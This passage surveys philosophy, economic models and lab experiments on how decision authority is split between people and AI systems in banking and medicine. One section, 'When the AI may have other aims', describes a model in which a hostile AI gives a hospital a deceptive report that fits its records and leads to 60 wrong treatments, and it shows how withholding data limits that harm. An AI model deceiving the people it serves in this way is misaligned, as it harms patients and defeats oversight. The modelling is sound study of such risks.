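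People tend to undervalue benefits that are far in the future, and Kempt and colleagues would welcome help in correcting this. But if an adviser raises the woman's 6 to a 9 because she "really" cares more about her future health, it is hard to tell whether the adviser is clarifying her values or replacing them. Kempt and colleagues recognise the danger that software will profile people and fill in the table for them. Letting the woman see and reject each entry would help.

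Kempt and colleagues think that machines can sometimes support autonomy when the people around someone don't. A young pregnant woman in a very conservative community may be unable to discuss abortion with her family or friends. A chatbot could help her work out her finances, find a clinic and consider what she wants. But the chatbot would extrapolate its suggestions from her data and other users' data, with no judgement of her as a person. It also has no interests of its own, and nobody can meaningfully blame it. Kempt and colleagues conclude that machines can add to people's relationships but should not replace them.

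Deference seems acceptable, then, when a person has chosen it and can stop, has grounds for thinking the source reliable in this sort of case, and can expect somebody to answer for mistakes. A map easily meets these conditions because its user will soon notice if it doesn't match the street signs. Deferring to a cardiologist meets them because the family doctor can ask questions and a licensing body can act if the cardiologist is negligent. Deferring to an AI system might also meet them if a hospital tests the system on patients like its own and takes responsibility for the results. The objection therefore shows that people can follow advice without losing their autonomy, but it doesn't justify deference by users who have no way of telling good advice from bad.

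### The master who depends on the servant

According to a much older argument, the danger lies in mastery itself. In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, published in 1807, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel imagines two conscious beings who each want the other to acknowledge them as free. They begin a fight to the death, though killing the opponent would make that acknowledgment impossible. The fight ends when one of them, afraid of dying, submits and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes the master.

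The bondsman obeys the master and does the work, so the master can enjoy things without making them. But the master's acknowledgement comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal, so it is worth little to him, and he deals with the material world only through the bondsman. The bondsman meanwhile shapes objects that last, and recognises in them that he has "a mind of his own". Hegel concludes that mastery turns out to be the reverse of what the master wanted it to be.

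In *The tragedy of the master*, the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh (2015) applies this to automation. He argues that people remaining masters is a greater problem than robots enslaving them, which is the usual warning, and that automation threatens to make people "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters". He defines work as mixing one's labour with nature. On this definition, supervising a machine isn't work, but repairing one is, because the repairer handles the material and needs know-how. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot falls in between, because the action is still largely in her hands but she depends heavily on the equipment.

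Coeckelbergh doubts his own argument and questions whether anyone should think of people and technology as masters and slaves. He finds the comparison more useful for understanding relations among people, such as who gains power from automation and who loses a job.

Much of Hegel's story doesn't apply to AI. A loan-scoring system doesn't fear death, want acknowledgement or become self-aware through its work. In *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, Juchniewicz (2024) argues that recognition between people and technology can only go one way at a time. In *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, Nolen Gertz is more willing to put a machine in the place of Hegel's "other", and points to soldiers who named their robots, protected them and even risked their lives to save them. According to Juchniewicz, Gertz holds that the other need only *appear* to be conscious. This may explain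 the soldiers' behaviour, but it doesn't mean that the robots recognised them in return.

The claim that the master depends on the servant's work may prove less than it seems to, even in the original human case. Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, distinguishes a weak sense of dependence from a substantial one. Someone who throws litter into a neighbour's garden depends on the neighbour to have a garden, but that is hardly a weakness. Masters depend on slaves in this weak sense because nobody can be a master without slaves. Their dependence on slaves' labour is more substantial, but they may not mind it. Saunders cites Frantz Fanon, who wrote that the colonial master wants work from the slave, not recognition. A master who does want recognition could get it from other masters.

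For Saunders, mastery is wrong because it dominates another person. If a machine has no mind, using it dominates nobody, so this objection does not apply. A user who wants only results, such as a bank that wants its loans scored, also has no reason to feel defeated. Fanon's master is in the same position, except that he dominates a person.

Dependence on a tool may therefore make a person vulnerable without threatening her autonomy. A surgeon depends on electric light and would be in trouble if the power failed, but she still directs the operation. Pilots are a harder case. According to *The Tools of Their Tools*, a New Atlantis essay on the writer Nicholas Carr, automation has tended to make flying safer, but pilots' manual flying skills have decayed. A pilot who is out of practice is vulnerable if the automation fails. Her autonomy is at stake only if dependence also weakens her judgement,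 so that she can no longer tell whether the automation is flying well or decide when to take over.

A vulnerability can also become a loss of autonomy when someone else exploits it. If a clinic can no longer work without a particular diagnostic system, the company that sells it can change the settings or the terms, and the doctors will have to accept the changes. Coeckelbergh suggests looking for this kind of domination, of people by other people.

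### What a peer would have to do

In Hegel's account, the master wants an equal but ends up with a servant. If a machine could be an equal, the master-slave model would no longer apply. The argument against machines being equals is that peers must meet certain conditions for acting together, and machines fail at least one of them.

The best-known list comes from research on teamwork. In 2002, Christoffersen and Woods, in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two requirements for a machine: people must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started instead from what people require of one another. They listed four conditions:

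- **A basic compact:** the participants agree, often tacitly, to work towards shared goals and to signal if they are dropping out.
- **Mutual predictability:** each can anticipate what the others will do.
- **Mutual directability:** each can change what the others are doing as circumstances change.
- **Common ground:** they share relevant knowledge and assumptions, and repair misunderstandings.

The compact doesn't require affection or even identical aims. Drivers on a motorway each want to get home, and they cooperate by following the rules of the road. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to signal that others can no longer count on that driver to follow the rules.

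Aircraft automation failed these conditions. If ice on a wing makes the plane pull to one side, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. They learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over suddenly. A human co-pilot who kept correcting for the problem for ten minutes without mentioning it would be a bad colleague. A simple alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't solve this, because it tends to go off too early or too late.

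In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no machine then on the horizon could fully enter into the kind of compact people make. They thought machines might, at best, one day be teammates in the way that "a young child or a novice" can be. Much of that description is now out of date, because language models can discuss a goal, ask what an instruction means and explain a plan. But they still don't satisfy the conditions as people do. Klein and colleagues observed that making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable, and that people usually predict teammates by imagining what they themselves would do, which doesn't work well for machines.

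A fifth condition is *answerability*, meaning that a peer can be asked to justify what they did and can bear the consequences. Drivers rely on it, since the compact between strangers on a motorway would be much weaker without courts and insurers. An AI model can write an apology, but it has no licence or salary to lose. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) notes that humans can take ownership of work, face accountability and repair relationships, while AI may not bear these obligations.

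The machine's lack of accountability seems to be the strongest argument against treating it as a peer, because better performance doesn't remove it. The argument rules out equal standing but not the working arrangement, since a system could do everything the peer-to-peer model calls for without being accountable for any of it.

### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Many researchers call such a system a teammate. Their best reason is that the word draws designers' attention to coordination. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, describe the aim of making machines that "function less like tools and more like teammates". A designer with this aim will ask what the human needs to know and when, which the autopilot's designers apparently didn't ask. The word also doesn't have to imply equality, since the members of a surgical team are teammates but not equals.

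The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), arguing that computers aren't people and that designers who model them on human colleagues neglect what computers do differently and better. He prefers to speak of "supertools" that leave people in control and responsible. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object that collaboration suggests parties of similar status, which a commercial product and its user are not. Calling the product a co-worker can hide the company behind it. Other critics, summarised by Choudhuri and colleagues, add that talk of collaboration can obscure the human labour that goes into AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people.

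The two camps differ less on design than their vocabulary suggests. A supertool that shows what it is doing and responds to correction meets both of Christoffersen and Woods's requirements. The disagreement matters more when something goes wrong. If a hospital says that its AI "colleague" missed a tumour, the wording draws attention away from whoever bought, tested and installed the system. Calling the system a colleague may also encourage people to predict its behaviour by imagining what a human would do.

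Choudhuri and colleagues' own study shows that calling AI a partner doesn't settle how much authority it has. To check their analysis of interviews, they had three language models assign codes to the transcripts and took the majority vote as the models' joint answer. The models also gave reasons for their codes, and disagreements among the models helped the researchers find doubtful passages. But the models couldn't introduce new codes, and two human authors reviewed every assignment before it took effect, so humans kept the right to decide.

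### A physician who follows a better AI

All three arguments apply to a physician whose hospital uses an AI to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose that out of 100 patients, the AI is right about 90 and the physician would be right about 80 on her own. Both are right about 74 patients, only the AI is right about 16, only the physician is right about 6, and neither is right about 4.

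The doctor and the AI disagree about 22 patients, and the doctor is right about 6 of them. She gets 90 diagnoses right overall if she always follows the AI, and 80 if she always follows her own view. Unless she can identify those 6 cases, her best policy is to defer every time. That looks like competent judgement, so following the AI isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. She has good reasons for her policy, but she no longer decides each diagnosis herself.

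A warning when the AI was likely to be wrong would change this. Suppose it appeared in 8 of the 22 disagreements and she was right in 5 of those 8. Overruling the AI in those cases would gain 5 correct diagnoses and lose 3, for a total of 92. Buijsman and colleagues' remedy would then improve both her autonomy and her results. Without such a warning, the two conflict, and their argument alone doesn't give a reason to let 10 more patients in every 100 receive the wrong diagnosis.

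Whoever sets the threshold at which the AI raises an alarm decides how many unnecessary courses of antibiotics are acceptable to avoid one missed infection. A clinician who doesn't know the threshold may come to treat that trade-off as medical fact rather than weigh it by her own values. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't determine the treatment, because a dying patient may have sepsis and not want intensive care.

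The argument about mastery raises the question of how she knows that the AI is still better. The figure of 90 came from a test, and the hospital's patients may have changed since. If she can no longer diagnose sepsis unaided, she can't check the AI herself and has to trust whoever audits it. She then depends on others even for the judgement that made deferring reasonable. Assessing patients herself before she sees the AI's assessment would preserve some of her skill, but it would take more time.

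Accuracy doesn't make an AI the peer of the doctor it advises. If a patient dies, the family can demand an explanation from the doctor and from the hospital. The AI may supply reasons, but it can't be held to them. The doctor's position is worst if the hospital also penalises doctors who depart from the AI's advice, because she must then answer for decisions she wasn't really free to change.

Philosophers can identify these dangers without knowing how common they are. Only observation can show whether physicians can pick out the 6 patients in 22, whether warnings help them do so, and how quickly unaided skill fades. Who should set the alarm and who should have the final say also depend on what the physician, the hospital and the AI's maker each know and want.

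## Economic models of who should hold authority

Economists describe a hospital that employs a physician, or a bank that employs a loan officer, as a *principal* that relies on an *agent*. The two want slightly different things, and the agent can learn things the principal doesn't know. Economists use models of this relationship to work out how each side will behave if the other has the right to decide. The basic model predates modern AI, but recent versions add an AI system beside the agent or in the agent's place.

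### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, which is the right to decide, from *real authority*, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

Suppose a branch manager must approve every large loan but is too busy to read the files. He signs whatever the loan officer proposes, because changing a proposal blindly would probably make it worse. The manager has formal authority, but the loan officer has real authority. The German banks that followed the Schufa score were in much the same position as the manager.

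The manager could read the files, but then his right to overrule the officer would affect how hard she works. Suppose there are several ways to lend to a small firm, and she needs a week to work out how each would turn out. She prefers a loan that needs little follow-up, and he prefers a more profitable one. If he has studied the case too, he will choose the loan he prefers, and her week's work will make no difference. The more often she expects this to happen, the less she will investigate.

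In the model, the officer has probability e of learning what each option is worth, and she can raise e by working harder. The manager's probability is E. Her favourite option is worth b to her, and his favourite is worth βb to her, where β is at most 1. If he can overrule her, her knowledge helps her only when he is uninformed, so her gain from a little more effort is (1 − E)b. If he can't, she gets her favourite whenever she is informed, and her gain is (1 − βE)b. With E = 0.6, β = 0.5 and b = 1, the gain is 0.4 if he can overrule her and 0.7 if he can't.

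This argument applies to work in which someone has to discover the right action. Aghion and Tirole contrast such work with policing, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. For example, a loan officer who might skip an identity check needs supervision, but the same officer may do better with less of it when working out whether a seasonal business will survive the winter.

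A manager who delegates loses control, because he can't stop an informed loan officer from choosing a less profitable loan. He can instead keep formal authority and still encourage initiative, for example by supervising so many people that he rarely has time to interfere, or by building a reputation for interfering only in important cases.

Formal authority also affects what people disclose. An officer whose aims differ a lot from her manager's has a reason to hide early findings, because they would help him learn enough to overrule her. An officer who writes down her reasoning for a system that learns from it may have a similar incentive to hold back.

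### Giving the principal an AI

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager has to spend time becoming informed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) have an AI do this research with no extra time or effort, and ask whether the human or the AI should have decision authority.

In their model, an organisation such as a bank can choose among several projects that look alike at first:

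| Project | Payoff to the bank | Payoff to the officer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's favourite | B | βb |
| The officer's favourite | αB | b |
| A bad project | a large loss | a large loss |
| No project | 0 | 0 |

The parameters α and β, each above 0 and at most 1, measure how well the two sides' aims match. If α is 0.8, the bank gets 80 per cent of its best result when the officer chooses her favourite project. The bad projects are so costly that nobody would choose a project without information.

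The AI learns all the payoffs with probability E, its capability, and then picks the bank's preferred option. The officer learns them with probability e, which takes effort g(e), and this effort rises more steeply as e approaches 1. The bank first assigns authority, knowing E. The officer then decides how hard to work. Finally, the side without authority reports what it has found, and the side with authority chooses.

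If the officer has authority and is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is uninformed, she accepts the AI's recommendation when it has one. The expected payoffs under human authority are:

- **Bank:** eαB + (1 − e)EB
- **Officer:** eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has authority, it picks the bank's favourite when it is informed, and the officer's suggestion goes ahead when only she is informed. The expected payoffs under AI authority are:

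- **Bank:** EB + (1 − E)eαB
- **Officer:** Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The officer works until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings her. Under her own authority, becoming informed gives her b instead of the Eβb that she could expect from the AI. Under AI authority, it gives her b only if the AI has found nothing. Writing g′ for the cost of a little more effort, her two effort levels satisfy:

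- **Human authority:** g′(e_H) = (1 − Eβ)b
- **AI authority:** g′(e_AI) = (1 − E)b

Because β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it. Either way, she works less as the AI improves, which Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". Dell'Acqua tested this prediction on recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

For given levels of effort, it matters who has authority only when the officer and the AI are both informed. If only one of them has an answer, that answer goes ahead anyway. When both do, AI authority gives the bank B and human authority gives it αB. The bank has to weigh this gain against the effort it loses. Comparing its two payoffs, AI authority is better if

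(1 − E)αe_AI ≥ (α − E)e_H

If E is at least α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the AI should always decide. If E is smaller than α, the condition becomes (1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e_H/e_AI. The left-hand side falls towards 1 as α rises towards 1, so as long as β is below 1, the officer should keep authority if her choices are good enough for the bank.

For costs of the form g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), the two effort conditions give e_H/e_AI = ((1 − Eβ)/(1 − E))^(1/γ). The 2020 working paper appears to print this fraction upside down. With γ = 1, the printed version would make AI authority best in every case, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that humans should sometimes decide.

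### A worked example

Let g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e, and let B = b = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The officer's effort is then 1 − 0.5E under her own authority and 1 − E under the AI's.

If E = 0.4, she chooses an effort of 0.8 with authority and 0.6 without it. The bank's payoff is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.720 under human authority, and 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.688 under AI authority. The same calculation for better AI systems gives:

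| AI capability (E) | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Bank's payoff, human authority | Bank's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

The bank does better under AI authority than under human authority when E is above 2/3. Without AI, though, the officer would choose an effort of 1 and the bank would get 0.80, more than it gets under either arrangement at E = 0.4 or E = 0.7. Using the AI benefits the bank only when E is above 0.75 under AI authority, or above 0.80 under human authority. At E = 0.7, a bank that had to use the AI should let it decide, but the bank would do better without the AI.

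The cost function makes the case without AI look better than it should, because an effort of 1 means that the unaided officer always finds out everything, which few loan officers do. Athey and colleagues rule this out in their general model by making the last step to certainty infinitely costly.

If effort cost twice as much, so that g(e) = e², the officer would work half as hard in every case. The bank would get 0.40 without AI, and 0.56 with human authority and an AI with E = 0.4. Any AI would then be an improvement. The AI should still take over at E = 2/3, because both effort levels halve and their ratio stays the same. The cost of effort therefore affects the conclusion about whether to use AI more than the conclusion about who should decide.

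### Four types of AI

A bank can also choose how good its AI is, and it may not want the best one available. Athey and colleagues derive four types:

| Type | Who decides | What the organisation wants | When this makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | The most reliable AI possible | A highly capable and unbiased AI is available |
| Unreliable AI | AI | A less reliable AI than it could have | The human's aims are poorly aligned, but a better AI would sharply reduce effort that the organisation still needs |
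| Augmentation AI | Human | A more reliable, less biased AI | The AI is fairly weak, the human is well aligned, and a better AI hardly reduces effort |
| Antagonistic AI | Human | An AI biased towards options the human dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the human is well aligned, and a better AI sharply reduces effort |

Antagonistic AI can benefit an organisation. In the worked example with E = 0.4 and human authority, if half the AI's recommendations are for a project worth 0.8 to the bank and only 0.1 to the officer, she raises her effort from 0.80 to 0.88 to avoid them, and the bank's payoff rises from 0.720 to 0.747. If effort costs twice as much, the same bias lowers the bank's payoff slightly, from 0.560 to 0.554. An organisation would need to know how strongly people's effort responds before it could gain from this. The model also leaves out customers and patients, who might suffer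 from deliberately bad advice.

In all four types, the organisation assigns authority to earn the most it can, and gives no weight to the officer's own interest in deciding. As Athey explains in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, a firm might leave a human in charge even if the AI decides better, because being in charge motivates people to pay attention.

### Workers, solvers and autonomous AI

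The model so far has one officer and one AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models an economy of firms in which people with less knowledge pass difficult problems to people with more.

Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems they can solve alone. *Workers* attempt problems and take the ones they can't solve to a *solver*. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5, a solver can support two workers who can't solve anything, or four who can solve half their problems. The most knowledgeable people become solvers because they can apply their knowledge to many people's problems.

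Firms can rent copies of an AI, all with the same knowledge. An *autonomous* AI can be a worker or a solver, while a *non-autonomous* AI can only give advice, so it can't do a worker's job.

How an autonomous AI changes people's roles depends on how much it knows. A "basic" AI, which knows about as much as a human worker did before AI, takes over routine work, and some human workers become solvers. The best human solvers now help AI workers, so the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. An "advanced" AI, which knows as much as a human solver did, answers questions cheaply, and some human solvers move down to routine work.

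Ide and Talamàs illustrate this with knowledge spread evenly across the population, h = 0.5, and an AI that can solve 42.5 per cent of problems (basic) or 85 per cent (advanced). Solving their equations for these values gives the following pay, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
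| Basic AI, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advanced AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advanced AI, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |

With basic autonomous AI, the least knowledgeable worker gets help from someone who can solve only 53 per cent of problems, down from 76 per cent before AI. The most knowledgeable person gains because AI workers are cheap. An AI that only advises gives the least knowledgeable workers cheap help without competing with them.

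Total output is nevertheless higher with autonomous AI, because some computing capacity stands idle if AI can only advise. A government that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output. Ide and Talamàs think the difference between advisory and autonomous AI may also explain why the least skilled often gain most in studies of AI assistants, while job postings after the release of ChatGPT fell for entry-level office work and rose for executives.

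The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. If there is more AI capacity than work for it to do, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people are worse off.

Autonomy in this model means machine autonomy. Everyone wants the problem solved, so nobody has a reason to overrule anyone else, and the model can't be used to determine who should have the final word. It does show how machine autonomy affects who asks whom for help. An autonomous AI worker takes its hard cases to a human, as Fong's rover did, while a human worker asks for help from an AI that only advises.

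### When the AI may have other aims

Athey and colleagues assume that an informed AI serves the bank, apart from any bias the AI may have. But a designer can't completely specify an AI's rewards, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers every eventuality. *An Economy of AI Agents* therefore concludes of AI agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI that may be trying to harm the organisation that uses it. For example, a hospital might have 100 patients and know that 40 of them would benefit from a risky treatment, but not which 40. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each it treats wrongly. It gives the AI a new piece of data that divides the patients into a group of 40 and a group of 60.

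At best, the 40 are exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 40. At worst, a hostile AI reports that none of the 40 need treatment and that two-thirds of the group of 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report fits the hospital's records. The hospital treats all 60, none of whom benefit, and loses 60. If the hospital had given the AI no data, it would have treated nobody and lost nothing.

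The hospital can also limit the AI's influence by giving it only some of the patient data. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI gets a single attribute that separates 1 per cent of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment in at most that 1 per cent. Fudenberg and Liang compare withholding all such data to giving the human authority in Athey and colleagues' model. An organisation can therefore limit an AI's real authority without changing who has the formal right to decide.

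A person can limit the kinds of decision they hand over to an AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) includes a proof that delegating every kind of problem is rational only if the AI's values are almost perfectly aligned with the person's own. Delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational with moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough or can do enough that the person can't.

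### Information, effort and head office

People may look less carefully even when they have full authority and nobody is competing with them for it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives AI advice, chooses how much more information to gather at a cost, and then acts. Advice never lowers the expected quality of the decision if there are only two possibilities, such as a borrower who will repay and one who won't, but it can if there are three or more.

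Their example is a treatment that helps severely ill patients a lot, helps low-risk patients a little, and harms patients with a contraindication. Advice may make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have improved her decision. She is acting rationally, because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses, though her patients might weigh these differently. In such cases, decision quality can first fall and then rise as the advice becomes more informative, much as the bank's payoff did in the worked example.

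*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) finds a related effect on pay. In the model, AI makes satisfactory work much easier but excellent work only somewhat easier, so employers have to offer more to get excellent work. Some firms respond by replacing well-paid, demanding jobs with low-paid, undemanding ones, even when the better jobs would create more total value.

AI can also shift authority from one human to another, even if it has none itself. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), a café manager knows things about the neighbourhood that she can't easily pass on to the chain's headquarters. She has a stronger incentive to keep learning if she controls the café, because she could then profit from her knowledge even if negotiations with headquarters failed. But if AI can extract what she knows from sales data, headquarters can use it too. This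 makes central control more attractive, especially if the cafés' decisions affect one another. Local managers then lose autonomy.

Some economists expect humans to keep control at the beginning and end of AI agents' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an "AI Sandwich", in which people set the aims, AI agents do the work, and human experts check the results and accept liability. In terms of the four rights, people would set the goal and could overrule the agents, which would decide most cases. Aghion and Tirole's theory gives a reason to doubt that the final check would keep humans in control, because experts with too much to read will approve what they receive.

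How much one person can oversee therefore matters. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), AI reduces the time a manager must spend on each worker, but some decisions still need a person. If those decisions take at least 5 per cent of a manager's time per worker, no manager can supervise more than 20 workers, however good the AI becomes.

According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority before anyone checks its work, even if managers keep the formal right to sign off. *AI as Strategist* reaches the compatible result that AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. A bank that wanted to preserve its officers' control would have to look at who lists the options as well as who signs the decision.

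### What the models leave out

In Athey and colleagues' basic model, the AI either has the right answer or has nothing to report, so Buijsman and colleagues' main worry, that wrong advice looks like right advice, can't arise. The officer also knows exactly how capable the AI is, whereas a physician may have only an old test result for its AI to go on. And because the model covers a single decision, effort doesn't build skill. If officers who stopped deciding also lost the ability to judge difficult cases, a bank would have reason to wait until E was above 2/3 before handing over authority.

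These models also leave out any value that people place on deciding for themselves. Even without that value, moving authority from the officer in the worked example to the AI at E = 0.7 lowers her payoff by 0.166, from 0.561 to 0.395, while raising the bank's by only 0.007. Athey and colleagues assume that she stays in the job either way. If she could easily leave, the bank might have to raise her pay by far more than it gained to keep her.

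Aghion and Tirole do ask what would persuade an agent to stay. On what they call the participation view, a principal should delegate choices that matter much more to the agent than to the principal, such as clothing and hairstyle, because the agent will accept lower pay in return. The agent in their model still cares only about the outcome, so if β = 1, meaning that the principal's choice always suits the agent perfectly, she would give up her authority without compensation. A real employee might object to her employer choosing her hairstyle even if she liked the choice.

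In one recent model, *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), people's welfare depends on their autonomy, so an AI acting for someone can fail them by neglecting it. But a model can't determine how much autonomy is worth to people. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants' views on what to hand over to AI reflected the experience of taking part in an activity as well as trust and financial benefit. Laboratory experiments have put a monetary value on the right to decide. Even a small value could change who should hold authority. If the officer valued deciding at 0.01 and the bank had to compensate her for that alone, AI authority would no longer be worthwhile at E = 0.7, but it still would be at E = 0.9, where the bank gains 0.063.

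## Laboratory experiments on delegating single decisions

The physician who disagreed with a better AI about 22 patients in 100 could improve on its decisions only by identifying the 6 patients about whom she was right. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested whether people can do this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). They compared people who could pass images to an AI with an AI that could pass images to people, using photographs of animals and everyday objects.

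The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier that predates today's language models. For each image, it gives each of 1,000 classes a score, which researchers can read as the probability that the class is correct. On the 100 test images, its top score averaged 0.769 and it classified 77 images correctly, so the average top score was close to its accuracy.

### An image classifier and 449 people

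In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person chose from ten possible answers for each of the 100 images and earned a base fee plus five cents per correct answer.

One group classified the images alone. A second group also had a button that delegated an image to the AI, and they earned the five cents if the AI classified it correctly. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers. This was pure delegation, because people gave up authority over the decision before they knew what the AI would decide.

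The third group did the same task as the first. Afterwards, the researchers paired each member with the AI and worked out what would have happened if the AI had done the delegating. The AI would hand over any image on which its top score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. For example, if its top score was 0.60 for "poodle", the person's answer counted, but at 0.95 the AI's own answer did.

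| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| Humans delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI delegates to humans | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

The last row counts every image that at least one of the two got right, which is the most either could have got right by delegating perfectly. The row implies that in an average pairing, both got about 59 images right, only the AI got about 18 right, only the person about 13, and neither about 10.

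The AI's rule raised accuracy 10 points above the AI's own, out of a possible 13. Only 3 of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, as accuracy stayed above 84 per cent for thresholds from 0.65 to 0.81, the middle half of human performance.

People who could delegate did only 2.4 points better than people who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse than the AI alone. They would have scored 77 per cent if they had delegated all 100 decisions.

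### Why people delegated badly

The images that people chose to hand over explain much of this result. For 59 of the images, at least 70 per cent of the people working alone had chosen the right answer. Among these easier images, people delegated sensibly, handing over the hardest about 18 per cent of the time and the easiest about 2 per cent. Among the other 41, difficulty had almost no effect on how often people delegated. They handed over images that only a fifth of people could classify about 17 per cent of the time, and images that three-fifths could classify about 19 per cent of the time.

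In a second study, Fügener and colleagues examined whether people had not thought of a good rule, had been unwilling to use the AI, or had been unable to tell which images they would get wrong. The researchers asked 453 new participants to rate their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. A baseline group could delegate as before. The researchers advised a second group to delegate whenever their certainty was 3 or lower. For a third group, the software did this automatically and used a person's own answer only when their certainty was 4.

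| | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which was just significant, but accuracy was still not reliably better than the AI's. People had followed the rule, but their certainty was a poor guide to which hard images they should hand over.

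They had limited *metaknowledge*, which means knowing which cases one will get right. When people in the baseline group kept an image, they were right 43 per cent of the time at certainty 1 and 87 per cent of the time at certainty 4. Much of that difference probably reflects the contrast between easy and hard images, because among the hard images, average certainty hardly rose with accuracy.

Fügener and colleagues reject the explanation that people were averse to using an algorithm, because participants delegated the images they felt least certain about and delegated far more once they had a rule. This shows that people were willing to take advice, but without advice they may still have preferred to do the work themselves.

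A third study, with 289 people in 2021, gives some reason to suspect that poor metaknowledge was not the only obstacle to delegation. After every image, half of the participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This feedback changed neither their accuracy (about 54 per cent with it and 53 per cent without) nor the share of images they delegated (about 12 per cent in both groups). The typical participant delegated only about one image in 100. Fügener and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic, but careless workers could easily have earned more by delegating, and few did.

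In the second study, when the software delegated automatically, people reported higher certainty than the other groups did about images of the same difficulty. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some may have overstated their certainty to stop the software from taking the image away. If so, they gave up some accuracy and pay to keep making the decision.

### Three conditions for useful delegation

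Fügener and colleagues set out three conditions that let delegation beat the better of the two partners:

1. **Complementarity exists.** Each side gets some cases right that the other gets wrong.
2. **The delegating side recognises it.** It can tell which cases it should keep, which mainly requires metaknowledge.
3. **The delegating side follows an efficient rule.** It actually passes each case to whichever partner is better suited to it.

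They expect the first condition to hold wherever people can do a task without being able to explain how. For example, nobody can fully state the rules they use to recognise a poodle. A classifier learns its own rules from labelled pictures, so it is likely to misclassify different pictures from the ones people get wrong.

For the second condition, they argue that self-knowledge matters more than knowledge of the partner. Someone who hands over a case that she would have got wrong can't make the result worse, however bad her partner is. This is true if she is sure to be wrong, but in most doubtful cases she isn't. A loan officer who has a 60 per cent chance of judging an applicant correctly should hand the file over only if the AI's chance *on that applicant* is higher, so she also needs to know something about the AI.

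The image classifier met all three conditions. People met the first, failed the second, and met the third once they had been taught a rule. In a fourth study, the researchers made the images blurrier than those the classifier had learned from. Its accuracy fell to 54 per cent, while people working alone scored 48 per cent. With a threshold of 0.50, AI delegation still reached about 63 per cent, so the score remained useful for sorting even when the classifier was often wrong.

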